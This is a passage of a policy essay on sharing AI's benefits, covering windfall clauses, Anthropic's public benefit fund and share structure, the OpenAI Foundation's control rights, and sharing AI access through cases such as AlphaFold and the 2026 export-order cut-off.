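To get companies to join, Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only after every competitor has signed, so no company falls behind by signing first. Each company joins if it expects to do better with everyone in than with no clause. In their main example, two companies that don't yet know who is ahead both gain from pledging the entire windfall, as long as donation enmity is no more than about 0.4. Once the companies know their positions, they can usually still find a clause that helps them all, so an early signatory has little reason to abandon the clause partway through.

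The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can take full safety precautions without losing the race. In this model, such a developer has no reason to sign the pledge late, because it gains nothing from calming the race and the pledge would only cost it money.

Companies become more willing to sign as the race gets more dangerous, which happens when there are more competitors, more enmity between them or smaller gaps in capability. If the race is likely to end in disaster, companies expect so little from it that they prefer even an unattractive agreement. With enough competitors, a company would sign even if it would rather see a rival win than fund the chosen causes. Bova and colleagues advise against making a race more dangerous to get signatures, because the agreement might still fall through.

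The result helps explain how a pledge could reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it is not a forecast. The model is based on the assumptions that there is a single winner, that a disaster hurts every company equally, and that the winner will pay. Getting every competitor to sign would also be difficult, since some of the leading developers are in China.

### When the prize is power

Bova and colleagues assume that the prize is "divisible and fungible", so the winner can give away part of it and any part is as good as another. They allow that the prize might be market share or economic power instead of profits. But a pledge of profits divides only the money and leaves the winner in control of the technology.

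Multiplying the pledge by money's share of the prize accounts for this in the model. If money is half of what the companies are racing for, a 68% pledge gives away only 34% of the prize. The other numbers in the table are the same as in the example.

| Money's share of the prize | Share of the whole prize given away | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68% | 0% |
| 50% | 34% | 46% |
| 10% | 7% | 58% |
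| 0% | 0% | 60% |

A larger pledge helps only up to a point. If money is half of the prize and the companies pledge all of it, the chance of disaster is still 32%. Even these figures are probably optimistic, because they assume that a company minds a rival's power no more than a rival's wealth. Money does buy some power, which makes the result slightly less severe. But a promise from the winner to give away its profits would give a government racing for military advantage little reason to slow down.

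Nor would the clause divide control if the company paid in shares, because O'Keefe and colleagues would give those shares no votes.

### How a profit trigger fails

A company can stay under the threshold by spending its profits before it reports them. Suppose the $3 trillion company spends another $1.8 trillion on rented computing to train its next models. Its profit falls to $1.2 trillion, just below 1% of GWP, and its payment drops from $359 billion to under $11 billion. (If it bought the chips instead, their cost would reduce its profits over several years.) This need not be dishonest. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about companies making unnecessary investments to keep profits low, but in the 20% band a company saves only 20 cents for each dollar it spends, so it would lose money on useless investments. A developer wants computing anyway, though, and the clause makes it 20% cheaper. The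 public gets less money while the company gains computing that could extend its lead. The warning sign is that computing capacity and revenue keep rising while profit stays flat.

Refusing to let the company deduct such spending would discourage investment, as with the research costs in the subscription example. In the online discussion *FHI Report*, a commenter called Larks considers a moderately risky project that returns 20% before tax. Corporate tax of about 25% and a clause rate of 50% would cut the return to 5%, and the company would probably drop the project. The 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of GWP, and at the 20% rate the return would be 11%. O'Keefe conceded in reply that the clause would discourage some innovation but thought the benefits probably outweighed this harm.

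O'Keefe and colleagues also consider basing payments on the company's market value, which its managers cannot push down without upsetting shareholders. Under this approach, the company might owe money in a year when it made no profit.

Profits can also end up in another company. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the clause bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Selling the AI business to a company that has not signed would not reduce what an honest seller owes, because the sale price counts as profit. However, an owner who controls both companies could owe less by setting a low price. Warning signs include unusually cheap deals with related companies and large profits at firms in which the signatory holds less than a majority.

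Companies could also avoid the obligation by issuing new shares. Investors may prefer companies that have not signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting later investors' claims on windfall profits rank ahead of claims under the clause. Larks describes how founders could exploit an exemption for new shares by signing the clause, selling exempt shares until the original shares make up about 1% of the company, and then buying the original shares back. O'Keefe replied that, according to later advice, it would probably be better to issue special shares at signing, worth little at first, and hold them in trust.

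The threshold may also never be reached. If three rivals earned $1 trillion each instead of one company earning $3 trillion, each would owe $8.7 billion, for a total of $26 billion instead of $359 billion. AI companies would have earned the same amount overall, and a worker who lost her job would be no better off. A company could get the same discount by splitting into three and giving its shareholders stock in each part. Because the bands rise with the world economy, a company whose profits grow only at the same rate never gets closer to them. A drafter would have to track the whole industry's combined profits to spot this failure, and could also base the threshold on them.

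O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause may never pay out, since they designed it for an unlikely case and expect other policies to deal with the rest.

### Paying before the windfall

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue that waiting for a windfall is the central mistake, because the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. By then, the company may have enough political influence to overturn or ignore the promise.

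They also doubt that governments would let any company get that far. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the government broke it up. A company at the 1% line would have more than twice that share in profit alone. This objection conflicts with the other one, that the company would be too strong for governments, but if either is right, the company might pay nothing under the clause.

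They understate how much the clause would require when they write that a company earning 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of its profits. Under the schedule, it would donate 1.81% of *world output*, which is about 18% of its profits, or $2.3 trillion in 2026. Their point about timing does not depend on this figure.

Huang and Manning would rather spread ownership and opportunity early, which they call predistribution. They suggest rewarding the workers whose labour goes into AI and helping more people own part of AI companies, for instance by encouraging the companies to list their shares publicly. They would fund uses of AI in health, education and farming, and have developers support more languages before releasing a model. They also want investment in internet access, because over a billion people lack it and so cannot use AI services. Some of their other ideas, such as pooled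 computing and open-source development, share capabilities, so they address slow innovation and dependence on one supplier as well as income.

Getting companies to agree is difficult because all of these arrangements require somebody to give up money or control now, whether or not a windfall ever comes. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a public fund that takes shares from the start costs a company more in expectation, because an earlier obligation is a more probable one. Their clause is cheap to sign because its trigger is remote. One commenter in the *FHI Report* discussion, after checking with accountants, thought that a company might not even have to mention such a remote obligation in its annual report.

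O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that the low price has a drawback. A company that pays nothing for years never gets used to paying, and it may resist more strongly when the large bills approach. Starting payments early would help at little cost. If the 1% rate applied from the first dollar of profit, the $100 billion company would pay $1 billion a year, about the share of profit that large American companies typically donate already. The distributor would gain staff, experience and a record of payments to show a court. Huang and Manning want people to have ownership and access, which early payments would not provide. But they present predistribution as a complement to later payments, so a drafter can ask for both. The windfall pledge has to come first, because it becomes more expensive as the windfall gets closer.

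## Giving the public shares, with or without votes

A company can also give the public shares in itself. Shares are worth something as soon as investors expect profits, so the gift has value long before any windfall. But a share is a bundle of rights, and a company can hand over some of them and keep the rest. An ordinary share usually comes with:

- dividends, when the board chooses to pay them
- a sale value, which is whatever another investor will pay
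- votes on who sits on the board and on some large decisions, such as a merger
- the right to take directors to court for neglecting their duties

Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* notes that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Customers and the public have none of these rights, however much the company's decisions affect them.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and gives 50 of them to a public fund. If they are ordinary shares, the fund gets 5% of any dividends and 5% of the votes. If they are non-voting shares, it gets the same money and no votes. A newspaper could fairly describe either gift as "5% of the company". The company could instead give the fund one special share that pays nothing but lets the fund appoint four of the seven directors, enough to control the board.

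Unlike income, influence isn't proportional to the size of a holding. A fund that owns 5% of a company receives 5% of the dividends, but 5% of the votes may give it no influence if another shareholder has 51%. A plan therefore has to specify voting rights separately from rights to income. It should also say whether the public gets a fixed number of shares or a fixed percentage, because a fixed number becomes a smaller percentage each time the company issues new stock.

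### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

According to its filing of October 26, 2026, Anthropic had given its fund a fixed number of shares, 846,840,960. That was 5% of its total at the end of June, counting options and similar rights to shares. The shares are Class N, which carry no votes. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the filing with Anthropic's announcement eight days earlier, which made the gift subject to stockholder approval. The filing reports the contribution but does not mention a stockholder vote.

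The company has since gone public, and its shares began trading on November 19. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed, with investors buying 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the record sum as $81.3 billion, which leaves out 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy.

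The value of the public's stake can fall as quickly as it rises. The fund's shares were worth $70 billion at the offer price and $82 billion by the end of the first day, when the price closed at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. In October, Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, had put the pledge at $48 billion, which matches investors' $965 billion valuation of the company in May.

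Even $82 billion would fund a one-time payment of only about $240 to each American, or about $10 to everyone alive. If the fund paid only people who had lost their jobs to AI, and there were ten million of them, each could get $8,200.

The fund also has no regular income to pay out. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the company's dividend policy under the heading "There Will Be No Dividends". The fund can raise cash by selling shares, but it then gives up any future growth in their value. Selling 5% of its holding each year would raise about $4 billion in the first year at a price of $97 a share.

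### Larger gifts as the price rises

Each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the $83 offer price, Anthropic's board can issue the fund up to 2% of the company in new shares. To meet a milestone, the closing price has to be above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and the average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued has to be above it too. The first milestone is $124.50, which the company cannot meet before about April 2027 because its shares will not have traded for 90 days until then.

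The table assumes that the board makes every addition in full and that Anthropic issues no other shares.

| Share price | Fund's stake with every addition | Value of that stake | Value of the original shares alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | 5.0% | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | 6.9% | $148 billion | $105 billion |
| $186.75 | 8.7% | $286 billion | $158 billion |
| $280.13 | 10.5% | $528 billion | $237 billion |

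The other stockholders pay for the additions, because new shares make each existing share a slightly smaller part of the company. If the stock has risen 50%, adding 2% more shares lowers the value of their holdings by about 2%, which is easy to bear after such a gain.

In one respect, this plan is an early working version of the windfall clause variant that bases payments on a company's market value, and its milestones start much lower than a windfall. But the windfall clause would oblige the company to pay, whereas Anthropic's board "may, in its discretion" issue the shares, so nobody can sue if it decides not to. Only the original 5% is firm, and even that depends on who holds it.

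### The owner of the fund

Anthropic owns all of the fund, which is a limited liability company (LLC). Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out and to whom until it approves a governance structure for the fund. The filing allows the fund to donate, transfer or sell its shares. For accounting purposes, Anthropic does not treat the shares as outstanding while its subsidiary holds them. This makes sense because Anthropic has set the shares aside to give away but still controls them.

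Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity so it could move between forms of giving. Work with both commercial value and public benefit, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, stays inside the company. The fund is meant to do things the company would not otherwise do. Anthropic gives the example of helping workers. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, but thinks "bolder approaches may be needed".

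In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, said that an LLC does not have to give anything away. A private foundation must pay out 5% of its assets each year, which Dean considers a low bar. For a fund worth $82 billion, that would be about $4 billion a year. He added that Anthropic could take all the money back if it chose. Nothing in the published terms contradicts him, though reversing a gift it has advertised would badly damage the company's reputation.

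In October Anthropic promised to publish more about the fund's structure and governance "in the coming months". The filing included the milestone rule but left governance to the board. The governance terms would answer Dean only if they moved the shares to an owner outside the company, or at least set a minimum yearly payout and barred the fund from returning money to Anthropic.

The terms also need to say who picks the beneficiaries. Some of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes sharp criticism of the movement from the Trump White House. After the fund's launch, a former White House official circulated an old blog post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the badness of an adult's death with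 an infant's. Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This limits one kind of influence, but the board will still have considerable influence because it can give away $82 billion.

Anthropic also describes the fund as part of a larger commitment of roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The other 15% or so was promised earlier, through the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their stock and a programme that matches employees' donations. The seven founders have about 240 million shares each, or 10% of the company between them, so their pledges probably make up about 8% and the employee programme most of the rest.

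### Who gets the votes

Anthropic has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who has it | Income rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, plus the fund | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | An LLC that the seven founders own | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
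| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. Stockholders elect the other three, but the founders have more votes than all other stockholders combined. According to the filing, as quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), ordinary investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Buying more stock doesn't help them, because the founders keep 50.1% of the stockholder vote however many shares Anthropic issues.

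There are two exceptions. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days.

A founder can therefore give away a lot of stock without losing any power. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say over the controlling vote. If all seven founders keep their pledges, they will give up 80% of their income rights but keep their entire 50.1% of the vote.

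The fund's shares could gain votes only if they left the fund. Class N stock generally becomes Class A stock when its owner sells or transfers it to someone unconnected with the company. If Anthropic gave the fund's shares to an independent charity, the charity would have perhaps 3% of the general vote. Those votes would not decide anything while the founders' share exists. After it lapses, they could matter, but only for the minority of seats that the trust does not fill. Directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, so a new majority of stockholders would need several years to replace all the directors that stockholders elect.

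### The case for keeping votes away from investors

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, Anthropic justifies the structure on the grounds that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that the structure protects that mission from investor pressure. The argument has some force for a public fund, because a fund that needs a high share price to pay its beneficiaries might well vote for directors who would release a profitable but unsafe model.

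Investors do not seem to lose money under such arrangements either. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Over their first three years, companies with more than one class of stock returned about 19 percentage points more than comparable companies, while those with a single class returned 2.4 points less. The figures suggest that a fund seeking only financial returns can accept non-voting stock. They don't show that founder control causes the better returns, because the founders of the most promising companies can probably insist on keeping the votes.

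Someone worried about power will be less satisfied and will look to the trust. Four of its five seats were filled in October, and the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law calls relying on five people for such important decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, and the public has no part in choosing their successors. Frazier also found no clear rule in the filing on whether the board has the final say over releasing a dangerous model.

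Even the trust's power over the board may not be final. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post from before the flotation, loops (2026) found no way in the company's charter at the time to abolish the trust's special stock without the trust's consent. But the trust operates under a separate, unpublished agreement, which loops presumed lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. A drafter who wants a body like this to represent the public should insist on seeing every document under which its powers can be removed.

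### A foundation that appoints the board

OpenAI combines income and control in one body, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The foundation has 26% of the stock. Olson values this stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth about $500 billion, far less than Anthropic's price in November.

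The foundation controls the company through a right to appoint and remove every director, recorded in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. This right is separate from its 26% stake, which would not normally be enough to choose the board. The same document covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

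This is a real share of control, which the Anthropic fund does not have. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the result was stronger than earlier proposals for OpenAI, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants with little control over the business. Anthropic's fund has roughly the role that those proposals would have given OpenAI's nonprofit.

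Whether the foundation will use its powers is harder to judge. Many of its directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise, and Aprill said of their position that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made exceptions for Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to overrule that decision if it disagrees.

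OpenAI's history gives some reason for doubt. In November 2023 the board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so the episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous release. But it suggests that a board needs the cooperation of staff and investors to enforce its decisions. The public also does not elect the foundation's directors, despite the foundation's public mission.

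### Shares for every child and a fund for the whole country

Hours after Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk promised that in 2027 he would give every child in the United States one share of SpaceX, his rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Marketplace that the gift would total roughly $10 billion at about $150 a share. She estimated that Musk could save about $7 billion in tax by giving through a charity, and said that $150 of stock would do nothing for anybody. Divided among the same children, the Anthropic fund's $82 billion would come to about $1,200 each.

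Musk's plan still has the advantage over Anthropic's that children own the shares they receive, so Musk can't take them back or choose what the children spend them on. Parents can also check whether the shares have arrived. But even if each share had a vote, tens of millions of children with one share each could hardly act together. A fund with the same shares could vote them as a block, so giving stock to individuals makes their income more secure but reduces their voting influence.

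Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported a much larger proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders, who called on June 1, 2026 for a US sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) with a 50% stake in AI companies. Half of Anthropic alone would have been worth about $820 billion at the first day's closing price, or $2,400 for each American. No company is likely to give up this much voluntarily, so Congress would have to pass a law.

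In a company with one vote per share, an owner with half the stock could block almost anything and would need just one more share to elect the whole board. At Anthropic, even a government that owned every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote, and the founders would outvote it every time. A law that transferred half the stock to the government would therefore give it half the income, but no control unless the law also rewrote the company's charter.

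| Arrangement | Size | Who has the shares | Control that comes with them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | 5%, about $82 billion | An LLC that Anthropic owns | None | Has its shares; the board decides payouts for now |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, about $130 billion | A nonprofit | Appoints and removes every director | In force since October 2025 |
| Musk's pledge | One SpaceX share per child, about $10 billion | Each child | Very little | Promised for 2027 |
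| Sanders's fund | 50% | A US state fund | Depends on the class of share and the company's charter | Proposed in June 2026 |

The public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed would own other assets besides shares. This would affect both the size of its returns and which developments in the AI industry would benefit it.

### A shareholder that also makes the rules

A government that owns shares in AI companies earns more when those companies face weak competition and light regulation, but it also writes the competition law and the safety rules. In the subscription example, a fund that owns half of the developer's stock would collect $800 if the developer had a monopoly. If competition pushed the price down to cost, the fund would get nothing, although buyers would be $2,400 better off.

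Safety decisions create the same problem. If stopping a release lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation whose committee gave the order would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on good causes. Anthropic's milestones make the conflict worse. With the share price around $124.50, a costly safety measure could keep the company below a milestone and deprive the fund of new shares worth up to $42 billion.

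One proposed remedy is to make the fund passive, with no votes. This stops ministers from using the shares to meddle in the company or push it to put profit before safety. But non-voting shares pay as much as any others, so the government still has a conflict of interest. A finance minister who wants a larger payout doesn't need a vote at Anthropic if the government can relax a rule or drop a competition case.

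Spreading the investments works better but doesn't always remove the conflict. Suppose the buyers in the subscription example are companies, and the fund owns 5% of each of them as well as 5% of the developer. Under monopoly it gets 5% of the developer's $1,600 profit and 5% of the buyers' $800 gain, or $120. Under competition it gets 5% of the buyers' $3,200 gain, or $160, so the fund earns more under competition. But if half of the buyers' gain goes to households, which have no shares to sell, the fund gets $100 under monopoly and $80 under competition. With these numbers, at least two-thirds of the gain has to go to companies in the fund's portfolio to remove the conflict.

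A fund also has to diversify beyond AI. If it bought stock in every leading developer and nothing else, it would gain whenever they stopped competing with one another.

The third remedy is to have independent managers run the fund under a fixed mandate, so that no minister can trade a favourable rule for a larger payout. Citizens who receive the payments would still have a reason to vote for lighter regulation, but the fund can weaken it by smoothing the payments. If it distributes 4% of its average value over the past five years, a safety rule that cuts the value by 10% lowers the next payment by only 2%.

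Governments already have this conflict because they tax profits. Suppose an American AI company earns $10 billion. The federal government takes $2.1 billion at the 21% corporate tax rate. If it also owned 5% of the stock, its share of the remaining profit would be about $400 million, which would increase its financial interest in the company by less than a fifth. A 50% stake would add nearly $4 billion and almost triple that interest. The objection is therefore much stronger against a plan like Sanders's than against a small stake, and a large fund needs all three safeguards.

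Another way to limit the conflict is to give the income and the votes to different bodies. The share held by Anthropic's trust earns nothing, so its trustees lose no money if the directors they elect choose an expensive delay. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation, however, have to weigh safety against their own organisation's wealth. For a plan meant to address power as well as income, Anthropic's arrangement is a better starting point than OpenAI's, provided that people outside the company choose the trustees and the founders and employees cannot overrule them.

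## Sharing services and results while keeping the model

A developer can also share services and published results while keeping the weights. Sharing these can do some things that giving money cannot, because a developer may refuse to sell its strongest model at any price, and some results are useful to everyone once someone produces them.

### What each form adds to money

Free or discounted use is the closest to cash. A school given $60 can do at least as much as one given a $60 subscription, since it can buy the subscription or something it needs more. Giving subscriptions instead of cash mostly benefits the giver. In the earlier example, each $60 subscription costs the developer $20 to supply, so with $600 it could give schools the cash for ten subscriptions or supply thirty itself. The saving shrinks if some recipients would otherwise have paid. OpenAI is offering both kinds of support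 for research on its policy ideas, with grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in API credits. Researchers can spend the grants with a rival company, but they can use the credits only with OpenAI.

In a 2024 podcast quoted by TechSpot, Sam Altman wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than a universal basic income. Each person would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research.

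A grant of computing time protects the recipient against price increases. Suppose a grant covers 1,000 hours on an AI chip at $2 an hour. If AI makes computing scarce and the price rises to $10, the grant still provides 1,000 hours, while the equivalent $2,000 in cash would buy only 200. If the price falls to 50 cents, the cash would buy 4,000 hours, and the recipient would be better off with cash.

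The right to resell would turn the grant back into something like money. Many people would probably sell, and the buyers might include the largest AI companies. The kind of grant also determines what the owner can run. Someone with time on a general-purpose chip can run an open-weight model, whereas someone with a slice of GPT-7 has an ordinary account with a quota. Altman has since moved toward "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted in Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. Weeks objects that private schemes of this kind could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on companies, and prefers legislation and progressive taxes.

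OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper proposes a "right to AI". OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* describes this as treating access to AI as essential infrastructure, with affordable, widespread availability and training. OpenAI's head of policy had described the idea the previous summer in *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025), comparing AI to electricity and clean water. The right he described included useful free tools and the freedom to change supplier and take one's data along, but not access to the most advanced models.

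Unlike cash, a legal right could give people grounds to complain when a supplier turns them away, provided that somebody owes them the service. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, points out that OpenAI's paper proposes that governments subsidise access, which means paying for what OpenAI sells. He adds that OpenAI lobbied against a California bill, SB 1047, that included a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, though he acknowledges that it may have objected to other parts of the bill or to a state making such rules. OpenAI lists a project at a Brussels think tank, the European Centre for International Political Economy, that will develop a practical framework for the right. For the right to be enforceable, the framework would have to specify which model people can use, how much they can use it, who pays,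 and where they can appeal.

Early access is the form of sharing that money can least replace. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at hacking. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had an equally good tool. This head start also benefits anyone who uses their software, without their needing an account.

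A head start is only useful to those who can act on it, and the volunteers who maintain many widely used programs may not have time to repair flaws as fast as a model can find them. Money for staff might do more good than wider access to the model. Anthropic also chose who took part, and organisations it left out had to wait for others to make the repairs.

Publishing results gives readers the freest access, because they need no account and can keep what they download, but the developer still chooses which questions to investigate.

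### AlphaFold from database to download

Google DeepMind has shared its AlphaFold models in several of these ways. The models predict the shapes of proteins, the long chains of amino acids that carry out most functions in living cells. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. A year later they expanded it to more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those then catalogued. A biologist studying a neglected parasite could download the predicted structures of its proteins, and so could a drug company. No research grant could have paid for that many laboratory measurements, which would cost $200 billion even at $1,000 per protein, far less than the work usually costs.

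The database could not help a scientist who had just designed a protein not found in nature. But she could run AlphaFold 2 herself, because DeepMind had also published its code and weights. According to Mindplex, scientists adapted earlier versions of AlphaFold to new purposes, such as designing proteins for medical targets.

AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, can also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. This time DeepMind offered only a web server. Scientists could submit their own proteins up to ten times a day for non-commercial work, but they could not model how proteins fit together with potential drugs. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that DeepMind set these limits because it did not want to compromise the business of its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which was using the model to discover drugs.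 The limits protected a commercial lead rather than safety, although safety measures would work in the same way.

The quota ruled out some kinds of research. A team that wanted to test 5,000 pairs of proteins would have needed 500 days, or 250 after DeepMind raised the limit to 20 a day. If a prediction takes five minutes on one chip, the same team could finish in under two days with its own copy of the model and ten chips.

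More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, as Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist in San Francisco, complained that researchers could not test or reproduce the published claims. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and did so that November. According to a *Nature* report quoted by Human Progress, anyone could then download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and only on request. DeepMind decides whether to grant each request, as Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available* notes. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told fellow users to expect to wait two or three days.

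An approved academic could then model potential drugs, run thousands of predictions and study how the model worked, but a biotechnology start-up still could not. However, DeepMind had described its method in the original paper, and that same month a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a similar model that companies may use freely. The published method probably did more than the server to end DeepMind's exclusive position. Building a competitor to a frontier language model would be much harder, because it would take far more computing power and the leading developers no longer publish their methods in such detail.

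### Six controls that stay with the developer

The AlphaFold server had most of the controls that a developer keeps when it shares a service:

- **Price.** The developer can start charging for a free service once people rely on it.
- **Quotas.** Ten predictions a day is enough for a student's project but not for a large survey.
- **Terms of use.** The AlphaFold server's terms forbid people to train a similar prediction model on its results. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones.
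- **Version.** The public may get a weaker model, or get the best one later. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, it kept the more powerful Mythos 5 for a smaller group. Users can rarely check which model has answered them.
- **Refusal.** The developer can block certain requests or customers. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, a stand that Gardels praises.
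- **Withdrawal.** The developer can close one account or shut down the whole service.

The terms that forbid building rival models deserve the most attention in a sharing plan. A competitor can send a strong model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which costs far less than working out the answers independently. Developers want to prevent this, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that restricting access to stop imitation could also block uses with large social benefits. For instance, a health ministry might want to train a small model on a large one's answers and run it in clinics with poor internet connections. That would make the ministry less dependent on the developer, but a broadly worded term could forbid it. A drafter could ask for an exception for small models that serve a named public purpose.

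Developers enforce these terms. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken the terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice.

### Three cut-offs and what followed

OpenAI had never officially offered its service in China, but many Chinese developers had found ways to use it. In June 2024 OpenAI warned them that it would block their access from July 9. Its Chinese rivals Alibaba, Baidu and the start-up Zhipu quickly offered free credits and help with switching to their models, and they gained users that OpenAI lost.

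Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models in June 2025. Its chief executive said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf bought what capacity it could from other suppliers, asked customers to connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. Windsurf regained direct access in July, after a company other than OpenAI had bought it.

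The largest cut-off came on June 12, 2026, when the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). The government believed it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and replied that other public models could already do the same things (Devtake, *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the order as a reversal, because earlier American export controls had mostly covered chips.

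Companies that resold access had to stop as well. Vercel, which passes developers' requests to many AI models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and could not say when it would return. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that an American company might break export rules just by letting a foreign employee use such a model, or by running software that sends requests to it automatically.

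Customers could do little but use other models and complain. Researchers signed open letters, and members of Congress from both parties demanded the legal justification on June 18, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Europeans called the episode a "wake-up call" (Euronews, 2026: *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*). Some American organisations were the first to regain access, to Mythos 5 in late June (Euronews, 2026: *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*). The government then lifted the controls, and other customers began to regain access on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026: *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

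The interruption lasted less than three weeks and began three days after the models' launch. Few customers could have built anything important on them by then, and most could go back to what they had used the week before. A cut-off after three years of use would be much more disruptive. The order also showed that no contract with a developer can guarantee supply if the developer's own government forbids it.

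All three groups had alternatives. If one developer had exclusive control of the most capable AI, a threat to cut off its customers would be more effective because their alternatives would be clearly worse.

### The Oxford framework

Researchers led from Oxford have proposed a way to widen access without spreading dangerous abilities. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, define benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and access to them, "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three pillars:

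1. redistributing economic gains
2. transferring technology and helping countries build the capacity to use it
3. preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities

They also set out what countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere would need to have in place before they could benefit.

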